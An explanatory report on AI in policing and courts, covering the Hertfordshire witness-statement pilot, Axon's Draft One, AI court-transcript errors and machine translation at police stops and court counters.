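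In *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) examined version 1 for the Open University between December 2024 and March 2025. The force had paused the project, so the researchers had only 14 AI statements and eight written by officers, all from test interviews or closed cases. They also interviewed three officers who had used ADA, along with other staff and the developer.

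| Average per statement | AI | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| Words per sentence | 18.7 | 26.8 |
| Characters per word | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Flesch reading ease (higher is easier) | 53.1 | 63.1 |

The AI statements had fewer grammar errors and shorter sentences than the officers' statements, but their longer words made them harder to read. Software that classifies writing styles labelled the AI texts "academic prose" six times as often as it did the officers' texts. One draft contained the word "insidious", which the officer knew the witness had not said. Good grammar is little help if the witness speaks very differently when giving evidence in court.

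The researchers also published extracts from two statements based on the same interview, with identifying details disguised. They differ on several facts:

| Detail | AI draft | Officer's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the assault | "a Sunday morning" | Sunday, February 18, 2024 |
| What came before it | The witness had locked their phone, and the man demanded access | The witness said they were leaving and refused to give him money |
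| The assault | He attempted to strangle the witness | He pinned the witness down with his hands around their neck |
| The witness's emergency call, on another day | He took the phone and disconnected the call | He knocked the phone out of the witness's hand |

These differences could affect the charge or give the defence something to challenge. Only the source recording could show which version is right, because the officer could also have misremembered or simplified what the witness said.

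The trial's error log provides clearer evidence of hallucinations. One draft described a woman's height and hair when nobody had described her. Another gave a time for a threat when the witness had not mentioned one. A third added that the weather was clear and that nothing had blocked the witness's view. Good witness statements often include such details, which may be why the model supplied them. In the most damaging example, the model invented a sentence saying that a man had a history of violence but "has never been violent towards me", which could undermine the prosecution in a domestic abuse case.

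The log doesn't show how often hallucinations occurred, and it contains only those that somebody noticed. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird report that hallucinations became less common as the developer improved the software, but some fixes caused new errors. Omissions were common, and the drafts also included irrelevant people and jumbled the order of events, especially in complicated cases.

Most of the officers who used ADA thought it had sped up their work, and one, who has dyslexia, described a "huge" time saving. In the force's own data, however, incidents took an average of 18.5 minutes longer when officers used ADA. Investigations took 54 minutes longer, of which 48 were administrative work, while calls that did not involve a crime took 14 minutes longer. Only about 11% of the video calls required a statement, which probably explains why the average is close to the lower figure.

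Officers used ADA in too few incidents for a firm conclusion, and they were still learning the tool and reporting its faults. Calls may also have been longer because officers asked more questions. Still, the result shows why a draft generated in three minutes doesn't necessarily save time. Experienced officers with high standards gained the least because they spent longer correcting the drafts.

For version 2, officers asked for a page where they could check the people, places and times before the model wrote anything. They also wanted to see which parts of the transcript supported each of the "points to prove", the facts that prosecutors must establish for a particular offence. Both changes would let officers catch errors before the model turned them into fluent prose. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird concluded that version 1 had not proved the concept, but they supported testing version 2 and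 suggested trying simpler crimes such as shoplifting. A year later, in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) still described Walley and Glasspoole-Bird's evaluation as a notable exception in a field with little research.

### How Draft One works

The best-known American tool is Draft One, made by Axon, which also makes Tasers and is the largest US supplier of police body cameras. Draft One uses a version of ChatGPT to write a report from the audio of an officer's body camera. It does not use the video, so a gesture, an injury or a weapon appears in the draft only if somebody mentioned it.

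The draft contains placeholders in square brackets where the officer can add observations. EFF, which investigated the product in July 2025 using public records and Axon's manuals, notes that officers can also delete the placeholders. The officer then signs an acknowledgement that Draft One generated the report, and that they have reviewed it and made the edits needed to match their recollection. Axon told one police department that on at least three occasions a bug had let officers bypass its safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

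When EFF investigated Draft One, the software did not keep the first draft. Officers copied the text into the police report, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. An Axon product manager said this was "by design" and that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

Axon defended the design in a statement to Ars Technica for *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*. It said that officers remain responsible for their reports and that police have long kept only the final, approved version. One of its directors compared Draft One to a word processor, which doesn't require officers to save every draft.

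The comparison is weak, because a word processor doesn't write the report. With Draft One, both the officer and the model write text, and deleting the draft removes the record of which of them wrote each sentence. The body-camera recording can still show what people said. But if a report states that a suspect made a threatening gesture, nobody can tell whether the officer saw it or a model with no access to the video inferred it.

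Keeping drafts also has drawbacks. In England and Wales, police have to disclose every version of an AI-generated statement. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expected this to add at least three documents to a case that goes to court. Calder and colleagues warn that an invented detail could harm an honest witness even after an officer removed it, because the defence could suggest that the witness originally said it. A clear label on the first draft would reduce this risk. California and Utah have since passed laws on AI police reports.

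Some departments cannot tell which of their reports began as AI drafts. Draft One's logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but EFF found no way to export a list of the resulting reports. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 AI-drafted reports from about four months by searching for the disclosure sentence it requires in each one. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, who did not require such a sentence, told EFF they could not produce a list. Other departments had switched off features that identify AI-written reports, according to Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025).

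### How widely police use AI reports

*AI police reports are a growing concern* (The Independent, December 2, 2026) described police use of these tools as expanding. A national count would be difficult if departments can't identify their own AI-drafted reports.

Axon took $750 million in orders in 2025 for its "AI Era" plan, a package of AI products, which was about 10% of its total orders, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*. The plan covers more than Draft One, so the figure gives only a rough idea of the demand for AI-drafted reports. In its review of 2025, EFF warns that companies increasingly sell such products in bundles, so departments may buy more technology than they need.

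Ross Jones (2026) reports in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* that a small but growing number of Michigan departments use AI to draft reports. The prosecutor for Wayne County, which includes Detroit, has told officers to be cautious. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, went further and refused to accept any police narrative written with the help of AI. In their memo, they left open the possibility of accepting such reports when the technology improves.

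Most departments can't easily test the tools themselves. About three quarters of US law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers and therefore very few IT staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. These small agencies have to rely on the vendor or outside research.

### Time savings and accuracy

Axon says Draft One can halve the time it takes to write a report, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). The company also told Proof News that the tool saved officers 2.2 million minutes on 100,000 reports in its first year, or 22 minutes per report.

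Ian Adams and colleagues tested this claim in a randomised controlled trial, published in 2024 in the *Journal of Experimental Criminology*, and found no significant time saving. According to Walley and Glasspoole-Bird's summary of the study, one reason is that officers already used templates and standard phrases, so the AI partly automated work that was already quick.

The trial is better evidence than Axon's figures, which the company says come from many agencies' experiences. Departments that like a product are more likely to report good results, and without a comparison group they can't know how long the same reports would have taken without it. However, one trial of a 2024 product can't rule out time savings with newer versions or in other departments. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, reached a conclusion similar to the trial's after testing Draft One for three months and decided not to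 keep it, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). EFF found that some other agencies praised it, although results varied even between officers in the same department.

Adams and colleagues thought better reports might be a stronger reason to use AI than speed, since many police reports have poor spelling, grammar and tone. They cited an internal Axon study in which Draft One's reports had better terminology and coherence than officers' reports and were about as complete, neutral and objective. But these qualities are not the same as accuracy. The Hertfordshire drafts also had better grammar than officers' statements, but some contained invented evidence.

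Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, conclude that studies have found no time saving and that AI can introduce errors even when officers review the text. If so, an officer's signature does not guarantee an accurate report, although the case for AI also depends on how many errors officers make without it.

The most famous error came to light in Heber City, Utah, in December 2025. A draft report stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the software had treated dialogue from the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*, playing in the background, as part of the incident. A sergeant said in FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* that the error taught the department the importance of correcting the drafts.

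The department was trying out both Draft One and a rival product, Code Four, so the error was not necessarily Axon's. The AI Incident Database has a different account, in which the film was *Harry Potter* and the report also described a magic book that granted wishes. These may be two incidents or two versions of the same one.

An officer would easily spot the error in a report about turning into a frog, but the same fault could be dangerous with a different film. If a crime drama had been playing, the software might have added a threat or a mention of a gun to a report of a domestic dispute. To catch the error, the officer would have had to remember that nobody in the room had said those words.

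### The pause in England and Wales

In June 2026, Alex Murray, the head of the government's new Police AI centre, told forces in England and Wales to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice, including preparing court statements. Several forces had begun using commercial tools before anyone had fully assessed them, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*. Murray had stepped in to stop some of these projects. "We need to slow it down a bit," he said, arguing that the technology had to be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt".

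Murray said that all forces had a good policy on Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, under which staff had to check everything it produced. Such checking can fail when staff do not know that material came from AI, as had already happened at West Midlands Police. The force used Copilot while preparing material on whether to ban supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in November 2025. Copilot referred to disorder at an earlier match against West Ham, but there had been no such match. According to Calder and colleagues, the chief constable later explained that the force had believed the information came from a Google search.

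In a more serious case, a Derbyshire detective is suspended and under criminal investigation for allegedly instructing a chatbot to write case paperwork in ways intended to influence charging decisions. Thorne reports that several rape convictions are under review, but no charges had been brought at the time of his article. If the allegation is true, a more accurate model would not have solved the problem, because the fault lay in the detective's instructions. Investigators would need a record of those instructions as well as the finished documents.

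Murray sees more promise in uses of AI where the risks are easier to manage, such as searching CCTV footage. His centre is also developing tools to prepare case files and check their quality, with pilots starting in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027. Thorne warns that checking every important claim against the original evidence will use up some of the time that such tools save. He considers this necessary because somebody must be able to explain where the evidence came from.

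### Can a draft change what an officer remembers?

A police report should contain what the officer saw, heard and thought, including things the camera missed. An officer who reads an AI draft before writing anything down may start to remember the incident as the draft describes it. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) listed memory problems among his objections in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (2024).

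Psychological research makes this plausible. In experiments since the 1970s, people who saw an event and then read a false detail about it have often remembered seeing that detail. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. In the York experiments on interview transcripts, priming had a related effect on what people heard.

But neither the Hertfordshire evaluation nor Adams and colleagues' trial tested officers' memories, so the size of the effect in police work is unknown. An officer who took part in an event may resist a false suggestion about it better than a volunteer who watched one on film. The Hertfordshire officers noticed some invented details, including the word "insidious", but the evaluation could not show how many they accepted.

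A draft may also contain true information that the officer has forgotten. *Cops are using AI to write reports* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024) describes how Matt Gilmore, a police sergeant in Oklahoma City, found a fact in his AI draft that he did not remember hearing. Keeping the fact would make the account of the incident more complete, but the report is also supposed to be Gilmore's own evidence. If a defence lawyer asks him about the fact in court a year later, he may be unable to say whether he remembers hearing it or only reading it.

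AI drafting can also leave officers with fewer notes to check the draft against. One Hertfordshire officer normally took three or four pages of notes in an interview but took less than one with ADA. Officers said this let them pay more attention to the witness and ask better questions, which could improve their memory of the conversation. But with fewer notes, they rely on that memory to find mistakes unless they listen to the recording again.

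As a simple precaution, officers could record their own account before they see the draft. Some software, such as Truleo, another American product, already writes reports from an officer's spoken account instead of body-camera audio. The model can still add errors, but they can't have influenced the officer's first account. When several officers attend the same incident, separate accounts would also help to show that they had not copied each other. Calder and colleagues warn that AI could make officers' statements, which are often formulaic already, so similar that defence lawyers suggest collusion.

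Witnesses face a different problem, because someone else writes the first version of their statement whether or not the police use AI. A victim of domestic abuse who has just described an assault may be too tired or upset to question every phrase in a draft. If she later tells the court that her partner knocked the phone from her hand, but her signed statement says he took it and ended the call, a defence lawyer can use the difference to suggest she is unreliable.

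## AI errors in official court transcripts

When someone appeals against a conviction in the United States, the appeal judges normally rely on a certified transcript of the trial instead of hearing the witnesses again. A court reporter certifies the transcript by signing a statement that it is accurate. The judges use it to decide whether the evidence supported the verdict, whether the trial judge made a legal mistake, and whether the defence objected at the time.

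Traditionally, a court reporter sits in the courtroom and takes down every word on a stenotype, a machine for typing at the speed of speech. Tight budgets and demands for wider access have led many courts to replace these reporters with digital recording systems, according to the ABA Journal. Someone then has to transcribe the recording, and speech recognition software can produce the first draft.

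### Williams v. State

On July 23, 2026, the Indiana Court of Appeals decided the case of Rashaan Williams and listed errors in the trial transcript in a footnote. After a three-day trial, a jury had convicted Williams of selling drugs containing fentanyl to an Indianapolis woman who died. He received a 40-year sentence, as The Indiana Lawyer reported in *Man sentenced to 40 years in prison for selling narcotics to woman*. *Can AI Be Trusted To Do Anything Right?*, a post on the US law blog Simple Justice, quotes most of the footnote. The right-hand column below gives the harm each type of error could do in an appeal, not harm the court found in this one.

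| Error in the transcript | How such an error could affect an appeal |
|---|---|
| Typing errors that changed the meaning of testimony, questions or objections | The judges could rely on something that a witness never said. |
| Wrong names for witnesses and lawyers | The judges could connect evidence to the wrong witness. |
| A motion, presumably the prosecution's, attributed to the trial judge | The judge could appear to have acted without a request from either side. |
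| An objection, presumably the defence's, attributed to the bailiff, the officer who keeps order in court | The defence could appear not to have objected. |
| The prosecution's closing argument attributed to the trial judge | The judge could appear to have argued for a conviction. |

Attributing a defence objection to the wrong speaker could do the most damage. US appeal courts often refuse to consider a complaint that the defence did not raise at trial, so the defendant could lose an argument on appeal even if the transcript records every word of the objection correctly.

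In this case, the errors did not prevent the court from reviewing the trial. The judges could work out from context that a bailiff had not objected and that the trial judge had not delivered the prosecution's closing argument. But they wrote "presumably" when identifying who had made the motion and the objection, which suggests they inferred the speakers from the text and did not listen to a recording.

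They also suspected from the types of errors that generative AI "may have assisted" with the transcript, but did not identify any software. A human typist can also misspell a name or choose the wrong speaker label, so the errors alone can't prove that anyone used AI. The court called AI potentially useful but said that anyone who uses it must proofread the result.

Paul Felix almost certainly wrote the decision, though reports disagree. 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says* names Felix, who is listed as an appeal judge in the Court of Appeals of Indiana's *2025 Annual Report*. A post on Language Log, a blog written by linguists, names Jeffrey Marchal, but Marchal was the trial judge who sentenced Williams. The transcript had therefore attributed the prosecution's closing argument to Marchal.

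### Generative AI or speech recognition?

The Language Log post *"Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc* (2026) objects to the court's use of the term "generative AI". It argues that the errors almost certainly came from a first draft that the court reporter made with speech recognition software and failed to correct. Speech recognition and speaker attribution use technology similar to a chatbot's, but they identify words and voices in a recording rather than compose new text.

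A reader replied in the comments that the boundary is less clear than this. Some speech recognition products now include a large language model, and some chatbots accept audio directly. The court reporter might also have asked an AI assistant to tidy a draft. Whisper's invented sentences show that a speech recogniser can generate text too. Still, the errors in the footnote are wrong words, names and speakers, which are typical of speech recognition and speaker attribution. The quoted passages contain no mention of invented testimony.

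Chatbots and transcription programs need different precautions. If a chatbot had rewritten the testimony, the court could forbid reporters to edit with one, or require them to compare the edited version with the original draft. Neither measure would help if a transcription program had mistaken one voice for another. A reporter could obey a ban on "generative AI" and still file a transcript with the same errors, because many people would not think the ban covered transcription programs.

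Better recording helps more with errors in identifying speakers. If each person has a separate microphone recorded on its own channel, the software doesn't have to guess who is speaking from the sound of a voice. The court can also give the software or the typist a list of the witnesses and lawyers, whose names are on file before the trial starts. Someone still has to check the speaker labels, especially where people interrupt each other or speak away from a microphone.

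Prevail's *The Attribution Error an Indiana Judge Flagged* (2026) describes a process of this kind. Prevail, which sells transcription services to the legal profession, records remote participants on separate channels. When people share a room, its staff check the speaker labels during the hearing. Editors then compare every word with the recording before anyone certifies the transcript. Prevail is advertising its own product and gives no error rates, so its account shows what a careful process could include but not how well this one works.

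### The custody transcript in Virginia

Two months before the *Williams* decision, a Virginia judge refused to release an automatic transcript in *Fairfax v. Fairfax*, a child custody dispute involving Justin Fairfax, a former lieutenant governor of the state. Reason's *Court Refuses to Release Auto-Generated Transcript in Justin Fairfax Child Custody Trial* (2026) reproduces most of the order.

The court, in Fairfax County, had recently begun offering machine-generated transcripts of its recordings to parties who needed them. Nobody proofreads or corrects these transcripts. They are for information only, and nobody may rely on them unless all parties agree and the court gives permission. On April 17, 2026, a writer who was neither a party nor a witness asked for the transcript of the custody trial.

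Judge Timothy McEvoy reviewed the transcript and found it "replete with errors, omissions, and other inaccuracies". On May 22 he refused the request and ordered that the transcript not be released. A qualified court reporter had attended the trial and could produce a certified version, which McEvoy considered far more accurate.

The ruling is weaker evidence about AI than that quotation suggests. McEvoy did not name the software, count the errors or give examples. He also refused partly because he had to put the children's interests first and thought a misleading account of the trial could harm them, a reason that would not apply to most trials. In a commercial dispute, another judge might release an equally poor transcript with a warning on the first page.

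The refusal also made it harder for an outsider to find out what had happened in court. McEvoy wrote that the certified transcript should be available to the parties, but the person asking for it was not a party. According to Reason, a certified transcript would probably cost at least hundreds of dollars. Someone who can't pay that may have to rely on an inaccurate transcript or go without one.

### How accurate are court reporters?

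McEvoy's preference for a human reporter is reasonable, but certified transcripts contain errors too. In its footnote, the Indiana court quoted a 2001 decision, written long before courts had useful speech recognition, that called trial records "rarely if ever perfect".

In *Testifying While Black* (2019), the best-known test of court reporters, Taylor Jones, Jessica Kalbfeld and colleagues played recorded sentences in African American English to 27 court reporters who worked in Philadelphia's courts. The reporters transcribed each sentence and then paraphrased it to show whether they had understood it. Reporters must show at least 95% accuracy to become certified, but the certification tests do not measure how well they transcribe this dialect.

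In the experiment, the court reporters transcribed about 83% of the words correctly and made errors in roughly two of every five sentences. They paraphrased only about a third of the sentences correctly. When one speaker said "He don't be in that neighborhood", meaning that he isn't usually there, a reporter wrote "We going to be in this neighborhood". The transcription removes the negation, changes "he" to "we" and moves the event into the future. In a criminal trial, it could turn evidence that a man was not at the scene into a statement that the speaker was planning to go there.

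The researchers chose sentences with features of the dialect that might cause difficulty, and the reporters heard them without the context of a trial, so their error rate over a whole day of testimony would probably be lower. The study still shows that a reporter can be certified as highly accurate and misunderstand some witnesses.

Software also transcribes Black speakers poorly. In the 2020 test by Koenecke and colleagues, its error rate for Black speakers was about twice the court reporters' rate in Philadelphia. But the two tests used different recordings and counted errors differently, and the software is now obsolete, so we can't tell from these figures whether reporters or current software would do better. Finding out would require testing both on the same testimony.

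Kristin Anderson, a court reporter in Texas and president of the National Court Reporters Association, told the ABA Journal that she can ask people to repeat anything she may have misheard. Software that transcribes a recording later cannot do this, but a reporter will ask only if she realises that she may have misheard. The reporter who wrote "We going to be in this neighborhood" might have thought the sentence was clear.

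The advantage also disappears when a typist works from a recording of a trial they did not attend. They can replay a difficult passage, which a reporter relying on a stenotype alone can't do, but they can't ask the witness anything.

### Cost, delay and the shortage of staff

Waiting for a human transcript can hold up an appeal for months. In one Indiana murder case, a man sentenced to life in prison filed his appeal in January 2023. In July, the state's Supreme Court had to order the court reporter to file the full transcript within three days. It later held the reporter in contempt, as The Indiana Lawyer reported in *IN Supreme Court finds court reporter in contempt for delays*. This was an extreme case, but a defendant whose appeal depends on a transcript may be in prison while waiting for it.

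The National Center for State Courts, a non-profit that advises American state courts, examined the benefits and risks of AI transcription in 2026. Williamsburg Independent's *State court center studies AI transcription benefits and risks* (2026) describes AI-assisted transcription as a promising way for courts to make transcripts more widely available. The term "AI-assisted" matters because a transcript that a person has corrected against the recording differs from the one McEvoy reviewed.

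The Center also works with the Thomson Reuters Institute on a yearly survey of state courts. Thomson Reuters reports that 68% of the judges and court staff who responded in 2025 said their courts had been short of staff in the past year, and 61% expected shortages to continue. These figures cover all kinds of court staff, so they do not show how many court reporters courts lack. Thomson Reuters also sells AI products to lawyers and courts, so it has an interest in presenting AI as the solution to shortages.

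It is still uncertain whether AI will make certified transcripts cheaper. The software costs little to run, but the main expense may shift from typing to checking. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Research and Oversight of Artificial Intelligence AI in Courts Act of 2026*, would have a task force study whether the technology raises or lowers costs for litigants and whether it alters the words of people with speech impairments, accents or dialects. The British study of Justice Transcribe should help show whether AI lowers the cost of Crown Court trial transcripts, which private contractors now produce, according to the Law Society of Ireland.

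### Certifying the draft or keeping it out

In *Williams*, the Indiana court relied on a person to make sure that the official transcript was correct. The Virginia court in *Fairfax* instead kept the machine's draft separate from the official record, so the draft's errors could not reach an appeal unless the parties and the judge allowed it.

Certification makes a named person responsible for the transcript, but it improves accuracy only if that person checks the text. In the Williams transcript, the judge appeared to be giving the prosecution's closing argument. A careful reader should have noticed this error and could have corrected it without the audio. The error remained, which suggests that nobody read that page closely. The York experiments showed that a wrong word is harder to catch when it makes sense.

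Lawyers may not catch the errors either. Simple Justice points out that lawyers are supposed to proofread transcripts, but many don't, and few can remember who said what. A defendant often has a new lawyer for the appeal, who did not attend the trial and can't tell which passages are wrong. The new lawyer might have to ask the trial lawyer, whom the client may have just replaced. If the court has kept a recording, the lawyer can check the passage against it, as the judge did in *United States v. Smith*.

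Keeping the software's draft out of the record protects the record even if nobody notices the draft's errors. It also left the court in *Fairfax* with two independent accounts, because the reporter took down the trial without starting from the software's text. Comparing the two could reveal errors in both. However, an unofficial draft can still do harm. If a lawyer uses one to decide whether to appeal and it omits an objection, the client may lose a good argument before anyone orders the certified transcript.

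This safeguard also needs a court reporter. In a courtroom with only a recording system, any certified transcript must be made from the audio, and a typist with a long backlog will be tempted to start from the AI draft. The court is then relying on certification again. When the speaker uses African American English, the typist may also misunderstand the passages the software gets wrong, and so be less likely to notice the errors.

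KYCRA, a court reporters' association in Kentucky, notes that an appeal court may question a transcript three years after the trial, by which time the software could have changed several times. The association argues that the court would need to know which speech recognition engine processed the recording and when, and who is responsible for certifying its output. Court reporters have an obvious interest in making AI look troublesome, but this information would be easy to keep. If the Indiana reporter had filed it with the transcript, the appeal judges would not have had to guess whether AI was involved.

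## Machine translation at police stops and in courts

In September 2017, a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, for permission to search his car. Cruz-Zamora said "Yeah… yeah. Go. Yes," and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the federal district court in Kansas excluded the drugs from evidence because the government had not proved that Cruz-Zamora understood what he was agreeing to.

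US police can search a car without a warrant if they have probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime, or if the driver consents. The government has to prove that the consent was voluntary. When the police rely on consent alone, the prosecution can depend on how the officer's request to search was translated.

### "Can I find the car?"

Trooper Ryan Wolting typed his questions in English on the laptop in his patrol car. Cruz-Zamora, who spoke very little English, read the Spanish on the screen and answered aloud. Wolting testified that he typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", then pointed two fingers at his own eyes and at the car.

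Google Translate turned an officer's question, "Can I search the car," into "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which the software translated back into English as "Can I find the car?" "Buscar" means to look for, so the Spanish asked permission to look for the car rather than search it. Sara Gardner, a professional interpreter who reviewed the video of the stop, called the translation literally correct but said it was not the question the officer, Wolting, meant to ask.

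The patrol car's camera recorded Cruz-Zamora's answers but not the questions he was reading on the screen, and nobody had kept a record of those. Just before Cruz-Zamora said yes, Wolting had asked whether he understood, and Cruz-Zamora had said no. Gardner counted nine times during the stop that Cruz-Zamora said he didn't understand. Judge Carlos Murguia could not tell which question Cruz-Zamora had answered, or whether he had taken it for a question or an order.

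Prosecutors argued that the court should admit the drugs anyway because Wolting had reasonably relied on Google's translation. They pointed out that an officer who speaks no Spanish cannot check a human interpreter's work either. That is true, but an interpreter who knows the officer wants to look inside the car would not normally ask to find the car. Murguia accepted that an officer might use Google Translate to learn a driver's name or destination, but did not think it reasonable to rely on it for consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when better options existed. Wolting agreed that a live interpreter would have been more reliable, but had not known that one was available.

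### How later courts have ruled

Judges have been more willing to admit such evidence in later cases, including the Eighth Circuit appeals court's *United States v. Garcia-Garcia* (2020), a Pennsylvania federal court's *United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021), the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* (2025) and the Oregon Court of Appeals' *State v. Tetlctle* (2026).

| Case | How the officer asked | Answer | Was the consent valid? |
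|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia-Garcia | Used a phone app to ask about searching a "bolsa" (bag), then pointed at a suitcase and said "¿permite?" ("may I?") | "Sí", then a nod with raised hands | Yes, with one judge dissenting |
| Ramirez-Mendoza | Spoke English into Google Translate, which displayed the Spanish and read it aloud | "Uh-huh" and a nod | No, but the officer had probable cause |
| Ceja-Torres | Typed English into Google Translate | A nod | Yes |
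| Tetlctle | Spoke or typed English into an app called iTranslate | "Yeah" and "Sí" | Yes |

Prosecutors could use the evidence in all four cases. The apps were older than the dates of the rulings suggest, since the Garcia-Garcia search took place in 2017 and the Ramirez-Mendoza search in February 2020.

The judges who upheld consent relied heavily on suspects' sensible answers to other questions. Garcia-Garcia, for example, had answered five questions through the app without apparent difficulty. Such answers are reasonable evidence that the app worked in general, but a good translation of "Where are you going?" doesn't guarantee a good translation of a request to search. In the Pennsylvania case, Google Translate conveyed most of the conversation adequately, but it also produced "My boyfriend is a trailer" when Ramirez-Mendoza was describing a truck driver. Judge Matthew Brann wrote that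 the app "need only fail once" to invalidate a suspect's consent.

The courts also apply different legal tests. The Eighth Circuit asks whether a reasonable officer would have believed that the suspect consented. Under that test, a mistranslation that neither person notices will usually count against the suspect, because the officer saw no sign of confusion. Oregon's constitution requires judges to consider what the suspect actually understood.

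Translating a sentence back into English can be a misleading check. Ceja-Torres' lawyers produced screenshots in which Google Translate had turned "search" into the Spanish word for "register". The Sixth Circuit dismissed this as hypothetical, since nothing showed that it had happened at the roadside. The translation may also have been correct, because the Spanish verb "registrar" can mean "to register" but is also commonly used for searching a car or a person. Back-translation exposed a real problem with "buscar" in the Kansas case, but it could raise a false alarm about "registrar", and only someone who knows Spanish can tell the difference.

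The app in the Pennsylvania case had apparently used "registrar" too. The government called no witness to confirm that the word meant "to search", and Brann refused to assume that it did. He had a better reason to reject the consent, because the app had made the officer's "okay" part of a statement and the driver no longer heard a question she could say no to. The officer had said "would like to search the car to make sure, okay?" According to an FBI linguist, the Spanish meant "I like to search the car to make sure that it is all right."

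In Oregon, the deputy saved nothing from the app. The body-camera recording contains rain, traffic noise and several misunderstandings. When the deputy asked whether he could open the back of a rental truck, one of the men said, "Oh no, it might break the lock." After speaking more Spanish into the phone, the men agreed that he could cut the lock. The first answer could have been a refusal or a practical warning, and an interpreter could have asked which. The judges upheld the consent but warned that such a thin record "may very well result in suppression" in another case. The deputy had also used the app to translate the Miranda warnings, but the court did not decide whether those translations were adequate because the defence had not properly raised the point at trial.

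Saving the text would let an interpreter check it later, but it would not help the driver understand it at the time. Police don't need a live translation for a question they ask so often. A department can have a professional translate a consent form once and put copies in every car. Brann called such forms the "gold standard" when no translator is available, and found it odd that the officer had not looked for a form.

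### What live interpreting demands

A conversation is harder to translate than a document, because the software has to recognise the speech first and there is little time to correct the result. Interpreters work consecutively, speaking when someone pauses, or simultaneously, while the person is still talking. They also have to manage parts of the conversation that a translation app may ignore.

If a witness starts answering before a lawyer has finished the question, an interpreter can ask one of them to stop. Software may miss some of the overlapping speech, as in the York experiments on police interviews. An interpreter also has to keep hedges such as "I think", or a doubtful identification will sound certain.

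Court interpreters should also preserve register, meaning how formal, polite or coarse the speech is. A frightened teenager who answers in slang should not sound like a lawyer in English, because jurors may use a witness's manner to judge whether to believe them. Interpreters can also ask about an ambiguous phrase, such as "su chicle" in the traffic stop example.

### Translation apps at California court counters

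In August 2026, legal-aid groups wrote to California's Judicial Council about a speech translation app, officially a pilot, that court staff had used at counters, clerks' windows and self-help centres. Their letter, Language Access Advocates' *Language Access in California Courts* (2026), reports that at least 32 county courts used the app at various times between about 2020 and 2026.

The groups obtained logs through public records requests and compared some of the app's output with human translations:

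| What the person meant | What the app produced |
|---|---|
| I have a DUI (a drink- or drug-driving case) | I have an IUD (a contraceptive device) |
| I do not have so much money | I have so much money |
| I'm afraid he, she or they might do something to me | I'll be scared if you do something to me |
| "No contest", a plea that accepts a conviction without admitting guilt | No competition |
| Write the name of the person who is getting the restraining order, with a phone number and address | Write the name of the person who receives the phone number, and the address of the restraining order |

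The first error began with speech recognition, when the app transcribed the Spanish speaker's "DUI" as "DIU", the Spanish abbreviation for an IUD. It then translated "DIU" correctly. The speaker needed proof of having dealt with the case, but the clerk never worked this out and replied that the court had no cases for them.

English speakers had the same problem. A clerk was telling a person with a $700 fine about a form that lets people ask a judge to reduce a fine they can't afford. The app transcribed part of this as "Sting the judge to reduce a fever" and translated that accurately into Spanish. An interpreter would have known that the clerk hadn't said this, even without catching the exact words.

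In the third example, the Spanish "si me hace algo" does not specify who might do the harm, but "you" was an unlikely meaning because the person was asking for a restraining order. In another exchange, the app produced "Honda navi" and "Not alive handanovic". The groups think it had probably identified the wrong language. The clerk blamed the speaker, saying "you don't make sense", and ended the conversation.

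The groups chose these examples to support a complaint and did not report how many conversations went well, so the examples don't show how often the app failed. The exchanges with dates are from 2021 to 2023, which makes them poor evidence about current software. But courts kept using the app long afterwards, and reportedly stopped only in April 2026.

A survey of the app's use, which the National Center for State Courts presented in June 2025, found that the app was meant for short, simple exchanges when no other language help was reasonably available. Reviewers had checked some of the Spanish conversations but none in other languages. The courts had no systematic way to notice that the app had reversed the meaning of a Punjabi speaker's plea of poverty.

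### Accuracy by language

The Center's own guide, Spulak (2025), in *Machine Translation*, cites a test of Google Translate on hospital discharge instructions. The results, published in 2021, varied widely between languages:

| Language | Accurate translations |
|---|---|
| Spanish | 94% |
| Tagalog | 90% |
| Korean | 83% |
| Chinese | 82% |
| Farsi | 68% |
| Armenian | 55% |

These figures are for written text. If they applied to each sentence of a conversation, and errors were independent, the chance of at least one error in ten sentences would be 46% in Spanish and more than 99% in Armenian. Speech recognition errors would add to the risk.

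The absolute figures are out of date. Google announced in December 2025 that it was adding the translation abilities of its Gemini models to Google Translate, and current software is probably much more accurate. The gap between languages may have narrowed too, but a court shouldn't assume so without testing each language it uses, because a good result in Spanish is little evidence of accuracy in Armenian.

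Better models may still struggle with legal language. A 2025 study that Spulak cites found that ChatGPT's Arabic translations of legal documents lacked precise terminology and sometimes left it unclear who was responsible for what. ChatGPT had particular trouble with long sentences containing several clauses. A person who doesn't read English can't tell that a contract or court order has become ambiguous in translation.

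### Where the National Center for State Courts draws the line

Spulak separates uses mainly by how much harm an error could do:

| Use of machine translation | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting in the courtroom | Never | An error could violate someone's legal rights |
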